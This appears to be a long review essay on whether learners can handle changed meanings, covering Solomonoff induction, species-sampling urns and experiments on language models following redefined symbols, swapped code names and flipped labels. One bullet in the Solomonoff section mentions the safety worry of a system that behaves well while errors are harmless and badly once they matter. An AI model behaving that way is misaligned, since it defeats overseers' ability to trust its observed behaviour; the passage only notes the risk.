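The strongest version of the thesis comes from Solomonoff induction, a theory of ideal prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It covers every pattern that a computer program could produce, including patterns in which everything changes halfway, and does not assume that the data are drawn independently from the same distribution.

All observations can be encoded as one string of 0s and 1s that arrives bit by bit. Every program that could print such a string gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. (A technical restriction on the programming language keeps the sum of the weights from exceeding 1.) Each new observed bit rules out every program that printed a different bit in that position. The probability that the next bit is 1 is the share of the remaining weight held by programs that print 1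 next.

For example, a 10-bit program might print 0 forever, and a 25-bit program might print 0 a thousand times and then switch to 1. Both fit the first thousand observations equally well. The shorter program has 2¹⁵, or 32,768, times as much weight, so the predictor gives another 0 a high probability. If a 1 arrives instead, it rules out the shorter program but not the longer one, which was already among the predictor's hypotheses.

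The main guarantee is that if a program of K bits produces the actual string, the predictor makes at most K mistakes, however long the string. A mistake here means giving the actual next bit a probability of one half or less. The predictor's initial probability for the whole string is at least 2⁻ᴷ, because that program alone contributes that much. This probability is also the product of the probabilities that the predictor gives to each actual bit in turn. Each mistake at least halves the product, which can never fall below 2⁻ᴷ, so there can be at most K mistakes. When the source is random, the expected sum of squared errors in the predicted probabilities is at most about 0.35 K, where K is now the length of the shortest program that computes the source's probabilities.

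This scheme can accommodate a change of meaning with a modest increase in the limit on mistakes. Suppose 200 bits are enough to describe how people label gestures, and the labels reverse at an arbitrary point in the first million observations. Specifying that point takes about 20 more bits, and the instruction to reverse the labels might take another 30, so the limit on mistakes rises from 200 to 250. The predictor has a single distribution over entire histories, so "distribution shift", which means a difference between two distributions, has no strict meaning here.

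The guarantee has several costs:

- **No computer can run it.** The predictor would have to know what every program eventually prints, and no general method can determine that. Practical systems can only approximate it, with no general way to tell how close they are.
- **The bound depends on the programming language.** Translating between two languages adds a fixed number of bits, but that number could exceed all the data that a real learner will ever see. In a sufficiently odd language, "a thumbs-up turns into an insult tomorrow" is the shortest hypothesis.
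- **It assumes feedback.** The predictor sees the actual bit after every prediction. A deployed model that never learns the right answers gets no such correction.
- **It counts mistakes without weighing them.** Two programs can agree on a million observations and disagree on the next, which may be the one that matters most. In AI safety, one worry is a system that behaves well while errors are harmless and badly once they have consequences. A limit on the total number of mistakes does not rule that out.

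The source must also be computable. If it is not, there is no finite K and the bound does not apply.

### Can a fixed process produce new categories?

All the shifts discussed so far could involve a known set of answers. It is less obvious that a fixed process could produce a kind of thing that has never existed before, or that anyone could assign that thing a probability in advance. Statisticians call this the species-sampling problem, after the naturalist who arrives in new terrain without knowing which animals live there. Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, sets out an answer that goes back to the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan.

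Laplace's classical rule requires a complete list of t possible kinds. If kind j has appeared nⱼ times in n observations, its probability of appearing next is (nⱼ + 1)/(n + t). These probabilities sum to 1 over the list, so a kind outside it has probability 0. De Morgan added a slot for "something new", with probability 1/(n + t + 1).

An urn shows how this works without any initial list. The urn starts with one black ball of weight θ, a number that sets how readily new kinds appear. Each coloured ball has weight 1, and heavier balls are proportionally likelier to come up. Whenever someone draws the black ball, they put it back together with a ball of an entirely new colour. Whenever they draw a coloured ball, they put it back with another of the same colour. After n draws the urn contains n coloured balls, so

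P(new kind) = θ / (n + θ).

With θ = 2 and n = 98, the probability that the next draw gives a new colour is 2/100, or 2%. A colour that has already come up nⱼ times has probability nⱼ/(n + θ). The first 98 draws produce about eight colours on average, and after 998 draws the chance of a new one has fallen to 0.2%. That chance never reaches zero, and the number of colours grows without limit, although the rules of the urn never change.

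Zabell also explains how someone can have such beliefs without being able to name the kinds. They record only which observations match, not what each one was. The sequence "approval, approval, insult, approval" becomes a partition with observations 1, 2 and 4 in one group and 3 in another. With θ = 2, the probability of this partition is 1 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 2/5, or about 7%, and someone can calculate this before they know that insults exist. A partition with 1, 2 and 3 in one group and 4 in the other has the same probability, because the order of the observations doesn't matter under the rule.

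J. F. C. Kingman proved that every random partition in which order is irrelevant is a mixture of simple processes, each of which draws random points from one fixed distribution on a line. Some points have a positive probability and keep coming back, while the remaining probability is spread so thinly that no other point ever appears twice. So a fixed process can produce new kinds forever.

In the urn, the chance of a new kind does not depend on how many kinds have already appeared. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, analyses a more flexible rule with a second parameter, α, between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the α of Lesort and colleagues). If k kinds have appeared so far, the next observation is new with probability (αk + θ)/(n + θ). With θ = 2, α = 0.5 and n = 98, that is 6% if there have been eight kinds and 12% if there have been twenty. A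 reader who has met many invented words in a document would reasonably expect more, and this rule allows for that.

These rules suit newly created meanings better than reassigned ones. Suppose a thumbs-up has meant approval 98 times and then means an insult for the first time. The urn with θ = 2 gives approval a 97% chance on the next occasion and an insult 1%, and the two become equally likely only after 98 insults in total. The urn ignores the order of the examples, so it can't represent a switch from one meaning to another. In the earlier calculation with starting odds of 99 to 1, three contrary examples were enough because the learner had the hypothesis that the meaning had changed as a whole.

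Schipper shows that the rules also satisfy "reverse Bayesianism", under which discovering a new kind leaves the relative odds of the known kinds unchanged. This makes sense for a new species, since finding a panda should not change the relative odds of crows and sparrows. But when a thumbs-up acquires a new meaning, "a thumbs-up that means approval" should become less likely relative to "an open palm that means approval".

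More basically, the urn gives the probability that something new will appear, but not what the new thing means. A 2% chance of an unfamiliar meaning might help determine how often a model should stop and ask, but not what answer it should give.

### Does the thesis exclude anything?

One objection is that the fixed-process thesis is true of every possible history and therefore empty. For any training and test distributions, however unrelated, we can define a context variable C that is 0 for the training data and 1 for the test data. Both datasets then come from one joint distribution, and P(Y|X, C) never changes. The same construction works even if someone reassigns every label at random each morning. In the extreme case, every photograph has its own context, so C determines each past label perfectly but gives no information about the next label.

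This objection defeats the bookkeeping claim. The claim about learning can still hold if C is restricted, because the restrictions lead to testable predictions. If contexts recur, a learner with stored concepts should recover faster when an old context returns than a learner that starts afresh. If the inputs carry information about the context, models that receive several inputs from the same environment should identify it better than models that receive one, which is one of the conditions Müller and colleagues tested.

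Another restriction is that shifts change only a few mechanisms at a time. Barboza and colleagues call this the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis and note that it would favour local adaptation over complete retraining. For example, swapping two function names leaves the rest of the programming language unchanged, so a learner that represented the names separately from the functions could adapt by changing very little.

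Solomonoff's theory provides the most general restriction, which penalises C by the length of its description. Suppose a gesture's meaning can flip each day for 1,000 days. If it flips according to a weekly timetable, a few dozen bits describe the whole sequence, and the predictor soon stops making mistakes. If a coin toss decides the meaning each morning, describing the sequence takes about 1,000 bits. The bound then permits a mistake every day, so it guarantees nothing. Both sequences fit a fixed process with a context variable, but only the timetabled one has a pattern that a learner can discover.

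Meanings that someone stipulates on the spot are an intermediate case. A model has no stored concept that matches a new stipulation, but it may have learned the general practice of redefining terms. The fixed process is useful here only if the model represents that practice separately from its past instances, which experiments would need to test.

### The argument from unlistable uses

Every restriction on C still assumes a space of possible contexts and answers. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue that no one can define such a space in advance for affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that an environment presents to an organism with goals. Their main example is the use of an object, which, like the meaning of a sign, depends on who is involved and in what situation. They conclude that algorithms cannot achieve general intelligence. Even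 without that conclusion, their argument would challenge the fixed-process thesis, because a probability distribution needs a space of outcomes.

They begin by observing that nobody can list all the uses of a screwdriver. It can tighten screws, open a paint tin or wedge a door, and more uses appear as people acquire new goals and new objects to combine it with. It's plausible that nobody could actually write such a list, but it doesn't follow that there is no space of uses. Nobody can write out all the prime numbers either, yet a short rule determines exactly which numbers are prime.

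A generative rule can define a space without listing its contents, and for uses the rule can be very crude. A program that prints every string of letters, shortest first, will eventually print a description of every use that anyone could put in writing. A language model's possible answers form a similar space. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible answers of 20 pieces. The designers fixed that space before training began, and it already includes descriptions of uses and meanings that nobody has thought of.

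Roli and colleagues could answer that a string is not yet a use, because it has meaning only for someone with goals, and that the program cannot distinguish uses that work from nonsense. Both points are reasonable, but they concern what makes an outcome matter and how a learner finds the right one, not whether a space of outcomes exists.

In *What is consciousness?*, Kauffman and Roli (2021) make a stronger claim. They argue that because an object's uses are indefinite and have no natural order, one cannot even prove that two objects have the same set of uses, so set theory does not apply to uses and one cannot derive numbers or equations from them. This argument seems to rule out too much. One can arrange surnames alphabetically even though they have no natural order of merit, and describe a pile of sand by the positions of its grains even though the boundary of "heap" is vague. Similarly,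 one can put a probability distribution on physical states or written descriptions without first deciding what counts as a use.

Roli and colleagues next argue that no use of an object follows logically from another. The fact that an engine block works as a paperweight doesn't imply that its corners can crack coconuts. That is correct, but both uses follow from more basic facts about the block, which is heavy and hard and has sharp corners. Roli and colleagues grant that a program could deduce the second use from those facts and a rule about breakable things, but they object that someone must have supplied the relevant properties beforehand. But a small set of physical properties can support an enormous number of uses, so supplying the properties is a much smaller task than supplying the uses.

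They then argue that algorithms operate deductively on a fixed set of categories, and that induction and Bayesian updating have the same limit. For example, someone who concludes that all ravens are black must already have the categories "raven" and "black". The urn is a partial counterexample, because a few lines of code can run it and it opens a category for each new kind without needing a name or description in advance. Such a category records only that some observations match each other, so a learner would still have to find out what its members have in common. But even when each step of a program follows strictly from its code, its output can support conclusions about the world that go beyond its data, as with any program for statistical prediction.

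Roli and colleagues consider a robot that can experiment and needs to open a coconut with only an engine block. It might tip the block over or turn it, but it has no sign that it is getting closer until the coconut cracks, so success would be blind luck. This is a serious difficulty for any search without intermediate signs of progress, but it applies to organisms too. By Kauffman and Roli's own account, evolution proceeds by stumbling on new affordances, which natural selection then preserves. If blind variation is good enough for evolution, relying on it cannot disqualify a machine. How well current systems discover unexplained rules by acting is an empirical question, which benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-3 address.

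Roli and colleagues also anticipate the reply that deep learning finds categories nobody programmed. They answer that the training set-up implicitly defines the possible categories and that its designers choose the measure of success. The second point concerns where a model's goals come from, and a model that got all its goals from its designers could still form a category they had never considered.

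Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021) raise a different objection to the generative reply in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*. They argue that any theory that constructs novelties from defined states and an enumerable set of transformations must be incomplete, because these form a closed world by definition. Lesort and colleagues use "closed world" only for a finite set of contexts, whereas Boult and colleagues use it for any enumerable construction, even an infinite one. The program that prints every string is closed in this broader sense, but it can still produce something new forever. Such a construction is incomplete only if the real world contains novelties that it would never reach, and the definition alone does not show that any exist.

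They themselves define novelty by a test instead of a generator, so they don't have to say where novelties come from. A state is novel if it differs from everything experienced so far by more than some threshold, according to a measure suited to the task. The test still requires a space in which to measure the differences, and for simplicity they use a fixed space of real numbers. Deciding which differences matter is the hard part, and they warn that novel states may affect a task in unpredictable ways.

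The argument is most persuasive when it is about learners. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, distinguishes a small world, where every problem is well defined, from a large world, where information is scarce, ambiguous and often misleading. He places algorithms in the small world and organisms in the large one. Such a sharp division is doubtful, since a learner's inputs can be well-defined numbers and still leave their cause ambiguous, as with a photograph cropped to the hand. But a real learner has limited data and a limited range of hypotheses, which may not include the right one. That would be a failure of the learner's model, and the world could still be a fixed process too complex for the learner to represent.

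## Experiments that state a new meaning for words, constants and code

The most direct way to test whether a language model can override a learned meaning is to state a new meaning in the prompt. Researchers first ran such tests on redefined symbols and swapped function names, and later on physical constants, units, altered programming languages and ordinary words.

### The Redefine task

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which language models do worse as they get larger. Such tasks were of interest because larger models had generally done better at almost everything. The contest drew 99 submissions, 11 of which won prizes (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, *Inverse Scaling*, 2023).

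One winner, Redefine, gives a familiar symbol or word a new meaning and then asks an easy question about it. A typical prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. The organisers counted a model as correct if it gave "4" a higher probability than "3". The task has 1,244 items, and human workers who checked a random sample agreed with the intended answer every time.

The organisers tested several series of models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. The largest models used about 100,000 times as much computing power in training as the smallest. In every series, the largest model did worse on Redefine than the smallest. All the smallest models scored above 50%, the score expected from guessing, but in more than half of the series the largest model scored 50% or lower.

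McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to a "strong prior". Redefine makes a model's prompt conflict with its training, and larger models seem to rely more heavily on their training. A larger model may have learned more firmly that π begins with 3, which would raise the old meaning's starting odds in the earlier calculation. That alone does not predict inverse scaling, however, because a larger model might also have learned more firmly that people who redefine a term mean what they say.

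The good scores of the smallest models may also be misleading. The number 462 appears in the prompt, so a model that tends to repeat nearby text would favour "4" even if it didn't understand the redefinition. Scores could then fall with size partly because larger models repeat nearby text less. This can't fully explain scores below 50%, which mean that a model favours the old meaning.

### Larger models and solved examples

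On six of the contest's eleven tasks, accuracy fell as models grew to a certain size, then rose again in larger ones. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) reported this in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, after running all eleven tasks on PaLM, a family of Google models. The largest PaLM model had 540 billion parameters and took about five times as much computing power to train as any model in the contest.

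Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor" task, which in Redefine is to answer by the usual meaning. In this explanation, which they call speculative, small models can do neither task, medium-sized models can do only the distractor, and the largest models can ignore it.

Redefine was not one of the six. PaLM's accuracy on it kept falling as model size increased, up to the largest model, and only changes to the prompt stopped the decline. The table gives the percentage accuracy by number of parameters.

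| Prompt | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefinition and question only | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| Plus a solved example, chosen at random for each item | 64.8 | 68.2 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| Plus the same solved example for every item | 69.3 | 65.2 | 64.6 | 65.3 |
| Plus that example with its reasoning written out | 47.8 | 62.5 | 64.8 | 71.4 |

Adding a randomly chosen example to the prompt raised the largest model's accuracy by 25 percentage points, though it still got about three in ten items wrong. The example was a different item from the same dataset, so it generally wouldn't have contained the answer. It probably helped by showing the model that it should follow the redefinitions. If so, the largest model could already use many of the new meanings but needed more than the bare instruction to do so.

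When models wrote out their reasoning, accuracy rose with model size, but largely because the smallest model did much worse than before. The largest model's 71.4% was no better than the smallest model's score with no help. Models also had to write out an answer instead of choosing between two, so 50% is the wrong benchmark for that row.

Redefine is also a somewhat mixed test. In the example that Wei and colleagues wrote for it, the model must view a number as text and give the first digit of "998+109". The intended answer is 9, not the 1 that begins the sum, 1,107. No symbol changes value in this example, and the model only has to avoid adding the numbers. An average score over such items and redefinitions of π does not show how well a model handles either kind.

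### Swapped function names

Programming languages make the right answer easier to establish, because anyone can run the code. In Python, the built-in function `len` returns the length of an object, and `print` displays an object. The line `len, print = print, len` swaps the two names, so `print` then returns the length and `len` displays the object.

Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, tested whether models follow a redefinition in code. They collected 1,000 functions from public code on GitHub, each of which had a written description and used at least two built-in functions. Before each function, they added a line that swapped two of the built-in names. They then compared the original body, which was now wrong, with a version in which the two names were exchanged. A model passed if it gave the exchanged version a higher probability.

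In one item, `len` and `open` are swapped and the function has to read a file, so the correct code opens it with `len(path, 'rb')`.

This version of the test covered six families of models. Every model failed every item, so inverse scaling could show up only in how strongly a model favoured the wrong version. This preference grew with size in OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's OPT models, and followed no clear trend in Google's FLAN-T5. Among the models trained on code, it stayed roughly constant in Salesforce's CodeGen, while OpenAI's Codex appeared to improve with size, though there were only two Codex models. The InstructGPT models, which were trained to follow instructions, did worse than the GPT-3 models they were based on.

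Miceli-Barone and colleagues also swapped less standard functions, which came from the same projects or from outside libraries. The GPT-3 models still favoured the wrong version, but less strongly than with more standard functions. This supports the explanation that learned meanings cause the errors, because more familiar names would then be harder to reassign.

Programmers hardly ever swap `len` and `print`, so a model trained to imitate ordinary code has little reason to expect the consequences. A test of which text is likely may therefore not show whether the model can tell which code is correct. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also showed four chat models both complete programs, in both orders, and asked which was more likely to be correct. Two Claude models chose correctly 10% to 18% of the time, with the presumably larger one doing better, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did so less than 4% of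 the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so all four models chose by the old meaning in the great majority of cases.

### Constants and units with new values

Redefine mixes many kinds of item, but *Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) varied the size of the redefinition and the difficulty of the question separately. It gave new values to 15 constants: π, e, the golden ratio, the square root of 2, the imaginary unit i, zero, infinity and eight physical constants such as the speed of light. It also changed the conversion rates of 16 units, including the minute, the kilogram and the byte.

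The new values departed from the usual ones to increasing degrees. π became 4.5, then 500, then −10, and a minute became 100 seconds, then 500 million, then −50. For constants, there were also two kinds of swap, in which one constant took the value of another. In a near swap π took the value of the golden ratio, and in a far swap it took the value of Planck's constant, which is more than thirty orders of magnitude smaller.

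Each constant and unit had three questions of increasing difficulty. For π, the easiest asked for the first digit, the next for π times 3, and the hardest for the surface area of the Earth. The team tested 19 models from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Cohere and Amazon on these questions, in both free-text and multiple-choice form. They counted an answer as "anchored" if it would have been correct under the usual value.

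Redefine uses the same first-digit question, and some of these newer models handled it well. When the constants had their most unrealistic new values, the three Llama models gave anchored free-text answers at most 7% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet never did. The three Mistral models gave them for a third of the constants. After a far swap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate also rose to a third.

Models anchored much more often on the hardest questions. The table shows results for some of the models after a far swap, as percentages of the 15 constants.

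| Model | Correct under usual values (free text) | Anchored after far swap (free text) | Anchored after far swap (multiple choice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 53 | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 70B | 80 | 33 | 73 |
| Llama 405B | 73 | 53 | 93 |
| Mistral 7B | 33 | 27 | 20 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 67 | 47 | 73 |
| Mistral Large | 53 | 73 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87 | 60 | 73 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 93 | 40 | 33 |

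Anchoring increased with model size in both the Llama and Mistral families, at least when the models answered in free text. Anchoring was often worse with multiple choice, probably because the usual answer was among the options.

Stringli and colleagues conclude that performance degrades with scale, but they also report that larger models gave more correct answers after the redefinition. Correct answers and answers based on the old meaning can both become more common with scale, because small models make many other errors. For example, a model that can't calculate the Earth's surface area can't return the usual figure.

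One rough correction is to divide the anchoring rate by the share of questions the model answered correctly under the usual values. For Llama in free text, this gives 38%, 42% and 73% from the smallest model to the largest, so size still seems to matter. For Mistral it gives 80%, 70% and then more than 100%, because Mistral Large gave the usual answer more often after the swap than before it. That difference is three questions, and each cell has only 15, so small differences between models mean little.

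A more serious problem is that the expected answers to the hardest questions may be wrong. Redefining the symbol π doesn't change the size of the Earth. Someone who accepts that "π" now means −10 could reasonably reply that the Earth's surface area is still about 510 million square kilometres, and that the formula for it now needs a different symbol. Eleven of the 15 hardest questions never mention the redefined constant by name or symbol. Another is about the diagonal of a square with sides of 5 units after the square root of 2 is redefined as −2, but the diagonal of an actual square that size would still be about 7.1 units.

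This ambiguity could also explain why the more capable models anchored more on these questions. Across all 19 models, accuracy under the usual values correlated with anchoring after a swap at about 0.67 for the hardest questions in free text. The correlation was weak or negative for the two easier levels, whose questions mostly name the constant. Stringli and colleagues infer that more capable reasoners rely more on prior knowledge. But more capable models might also be more likely to assume the question is about the real Earth, which would not be a failure to use the new meaning.

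The results for units fit this alternative, since the questions usually name the redefined unit and models anchored less often. With the two most extreme sets of new values, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave no anchored answers at any level of difficulty. Stringli and colleagues suggest that models anchor less here because the usual conversion rates are less common in calculations. On the hardest free-text questions with the most extreme values, Mistral 7B anchored on 31% and Mistral Large on 13%, while the smallest and largest Llama models both anchored on 25%. These figures don't match the paper's statement that larger models anchored more on units.

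Changing the prompt helped only somewhat. On the hardest questions after a far swap, the best of three prompting methods beat the worst by 16 percentage points on average, and solved examples were the best method for half of the models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably reduce anchoring on constants. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, also made little difference.

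Stringli and colleagues also claim that false confidence rises with scale, based on refusals rather than the probabilities that models gave to their answers. Among free-text answers that were neither correct nor anchored, 56% were refusals for Llama 8B, 39% for Llama 70B and 1% for Llama 405B. For the Mistral models, from smallest to largest, the shares were 7%, 18% and 16%, so larger models did not consistently refuse less. Solved examples cut Llama 8B's share to 2%, which suggests that many of its refusals came from doubt about whether to accept the redefinition.

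Refusals could have distorted the comparison between model sizes, because a model that refuses a question cannot anchor on it. When Stringli and colleagues excluded refusals, Llama's anchoring rate on the hardest questions after a far swap still rose with model size, from 27% to 36% to 57%.

### Counterfactual rules and altered programming languages

A model can also fail on a redefinition because it misunderstood the new rule or because the task is hard under any rule. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) uses counterfactual tasks, which keep the reasoning of a familiar task but change one of its usual assumptions, such as adding in base 9 instead of base 10. It addresses the first possibility with a separate check of whether the model understood the changed assumption.

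The tested models, including GPT-4, consistently did much worse under the changed assumptions, with or without step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 usually did well on the comprehension check, so misunderstanding was not the main cause. In most cases the models still did better than guessing, which suggests they had some general ability and did not rely on memorised answers alone.

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found a similar gap in models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for correct answers. A model with 7 billion parameters fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on problems with contrary-to-fact rules, and one with 3 billion fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. The paper attributes these drops to the models reciting what they knew instead of applying the new premise. The larger model scored higher on both sets, and each kept about 55% of its original accuracy, so this pair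 shows no inverse scaling. In *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026), most image generators also scored low on 198 simple prompts with counterfactual rules.

Altered programming languages help separate the difficulty of a new rule from the difficulty of dropping an old one. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave 11 leading models the complete formal rules of a small C-like language, along with programs to trace without executing them. One task was to predict the final value of each variable.

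One version of the rules swapped the meanings of familiar operators, so that the plus sign subtracted, the minus sign added, "less than" meant "greater than", and "and" meant "or". Another version replaced the operators with letters from the rarely used Caucasian Albanian script, and only the supplied rules gave these letters a meaning. Comparing the two versions is the code equivalent of the earlier comparison between a reassigned word, "fork", and an invented one, "dax".

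Under the standard rules, the best accuracy on final values was about 90%. It fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points when the rules changed and the programs became more complex. That drop combines the effects of both changes, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of new meanings alone. The median program length ranged from 19 lines for human-written programs to 794 for randomly generated ones.

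The new letters also made the programs longer in tokens, the pieces of text that language models process. Each letter of the unfamiliar script took several tokens, so the median human-written program grew from 81 tokens to 142. This could make programs harder to follow for reasons unrelated to meaning.

Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, removed this drawback by choosing symbols that each take up one token, such as a star for addition. They also made the task easier by asking the model only whether a program would run or stop with an error, and which rule any error broke. Exchanging operators can still change the answer. When the multiplication and division signs are swapped, `5 * 0` causes a division-by-zero error and `5 / 0` does not.

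The open coding models in this test still did especially badly under both altered versions of the rules. Marinov and colleagues conclude that models rely on what they learned in training and don't systematically apply the supplied rules. The results with new symbols complicate that conclusion, because a star has no established meaning as an operator and the model therefore has much less to set aside. Part of the difficulty may come from keeping track of about twenty unfamiliar definitions at once, which would burden a human reader too.

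These two code studies are the closest substitute for a current test of swapped names, because no one appears to have published a rerun of Redefine, the Python swaps or the redefined constants on the leading models of late 2026. Most of the models in those original tests are several generations old. Their scores are good evidence that models can follow a learned meaning instead of the stated one, but don't reliably indicate how often the best current systems do this.

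### When a later sentence conflicts with the rule

All these tests ask a question right after stating a rule. In an ordinary document, other text usually comes between the two, and some of it may use the redefined word. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, tested how a single sentence between the rule and the question affects whether models follow the rule.

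The researchers chose 30 common English words and formed all 870 ordered pairs. For each pair, they prompted the model to interpret one word as if it were the other. The model then had to complete a sentence, and they recorded the probability of each of the two words as the next word. They used one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has about 14 billion parameters.

In the paper's example, the rule is that "letter" should be interpreted as "mouse", and the sentence to complete is "The cat chased the tiny gray ___". Averaged over all the pairs, the rule raised the probability of the instructed word ("letter" in the example) from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the usual word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%. So the model usually followed the rule when nothing came after it.

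Goworek and Dubossarsky then placed an unexplained sentence between the rule and the test. Some of these sentences used a word normally, as in "The mouse eats crumbs". Others replaced the first word with the second, as in "The letter eats crumbs", which suggests that "letter" means a mouse. Combining the two directions of the rule with the two kinds of sentence gives four relations.

| Relation | Stated rule | Later sentence | Effect on the completion |
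|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing | "letter" means mouse | The letter eats crumbs | Almost none |
| Contradicting | "mouse" means letter | The letter eats crumbs | The usual word becomes more likely than the instructed one |
| Competing | "letter" means mouse | The mouse eats crumbs | The usual word becomes more likely than the instructed one |
| Compatible | "mouse" means letter | The mouse eats crumbs | The instructed word becomes less likely, but the usual word doesn't gain correspondingly |

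A reinforcing sentence implies the same thing as the rule. A contradicting sentence implies the reverse. For example, if the rule is that "mouse" means a letter, the contradicting sentence uses "letter" for something that eats crumbs. One such sentence was enough to override an explicit instruction.

In the competing case, the sentence only shows that people still call a mouse a "mouse", although the model had been about to call it a "letter". It doesn't suggest a new meaning for either word. The preference reversed here as well. In the compatible case, "mouse" means a letter under the rule, but it also keeps its old meaning in the sentence. This seems to make "mouse" a less specific name for a letter and so a less likely completion.

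The competing reversal may not be an error, because a rule about how to interpret "letter" doesn't determine what to call a mouse. Someone who accepted that "letter" means mouse could still complete the sentence about the cat with "mouse", just as someone who learns a synonym can keep using the old word. Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge that their rule concerns interpretation, while their test measures which word the model produces. The 59% therefore partly reflects a choice of words that the rule didn't require.

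The contradicting reversal is harder to justify, but it does not necessarily mean that the model revised its interpretation. Language models tend to give more probability to words that appeared recently in the prompt, and in both reversals the word that becomes more likely is in the later sentence. Repetition alone does not explain the whole pattern, because in the compatible case the later sentence contains "mouse", yet "mouse" becomes less likely. The same sentences also had little effect when no rule came before them. For example, after "The letter eats crumbs" on its own, the probability of "mouse" in the sentence about the cat rose by about five percentage points, and the probability of "letter" barely changed.

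Goworek and Dubossarsky repeated the experiment on 56 of the pairs with four other wordings of the rule and found the same general pattern. They did not test other models or let this one reason before answering. If a model first wrote down which rule was in force, one later sentence might affect its answer less, or the model might interpret that sentence as the writer changing their mind.

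## Experiments that show the new meaning through examples, and training for it

A prompt can also convey a new meaning without stating it, through solved examples that all follow it. The most common test of this kind flips the labels in a familiar classification task. A full prompt could look like this:

```
Review: A triumph. I went back to see it again the next day.
Label: negative

Review: Dull, noisy and far too long.
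Label: positive

Review: The best performance of her career.
Label: negative

Review: I have never wanted my money back so badly.
Label: positive

Review: Warm, funny and beautifully acted.
Label:
```

The glowing reviews are labelled "negative" and the scathing ones "positive". The model isn't told that the labels are swapped, so it has to infer this from the examples. A model that follows the examples will label the last review "negative", while one that relies on the meanings it has learned will label it "positive".

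Some researchers score the answers against the ordinary labels, so a model that always follows the flipped labels in the examples scores 0%. Others flip the labels of the test items too, so the same model scores 100%. With two labels, each score is 100% minus the other.

### Random labels and flipped labels

An influential early result suggested that the labels in the examples hardly matter. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave language models 16 examples of a task and replaced the correct labels with random ones. They used up to 26 datasets and six models with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters. Each model answered in two ways, picking either the most likely label given the input or the label that made the input most likely. In nearly all of the 12 combinations of model and method, performance fell by no more than 5 percentage points.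 The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. When the team replaced the inputs with unrelated sentences, several models lost 3 to 16 points. The team concludes that examples mainly show a model which labels are available, what the inputs look like and how to format an answer. They suggest that the models do not learn new tasks from a prompt, if "learn" is taken strictly.

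Random labels are a weak test of whether a model can override a learned meaning, though. In the earlier Bayesian calculation, they would roughly cancel out, so even a model that used every label could still answer according to the learned meaning.

In a harder test on nine of the datasets, Min and colleagues gave every example a wrong label. When there are only two possible labels, this flips them. They tested two models, MetaICL with 774 million parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion. In three of four comparisons, the wrong labels preserved 92% to 100% of the improvement from correct examples. In the fourth, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification but still did better than with no examples. These models evidently took the format from the examples and the meaning of the labels from their training.

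Much larger models behaved differently. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels in six two-label tasks, such as detecting hate speech or duplicate questions. Each prompt contained 32 examples, 16 per label. Small models' answers barely changed, even when every label was flipped. But the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, measured against the ordinary labels, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so 77.5% of its answers followed the flip. The lowest accuracy for a PaLM model was 31%.

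The two studies are compatible. Most of the models in the 2022 study were small. The largest was GPT-3, which the 2023 team also counts as small because flipped labels only reduced its accuracy to chance. The 2023 prompts also had twice as many examples, and consistently flipped labels are much stronger evidence of a new meaning than random labels.

The 2023 team also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no learned connection to the task. This is the same comparison as the one between "fork" and "dax". Models almost always did better with the unrelated labels than with flipped ones. The difference was especially large for medium-sized models, which could learn a new labelling but had trouble ignoring the old one.

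Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, widened this difference. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the tuned version of the smallest PaLM model beat the original by 9.6 points. But when the labels were flipped, none of the tuned PaLM models followed the flip more often than chance. Instruction tuning does not always have this effect, since text-davinci-002, a model from OpenAI's InstructGPT family, followed the flip well.

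### Is there a threshold in size?

In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) dispute both earlier accounts. They tested Llama and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on nine tasks. They recorded the models' predictions for every number of examples from zero to the most the prompt could hold, and examined probabilities as well as accuracy.

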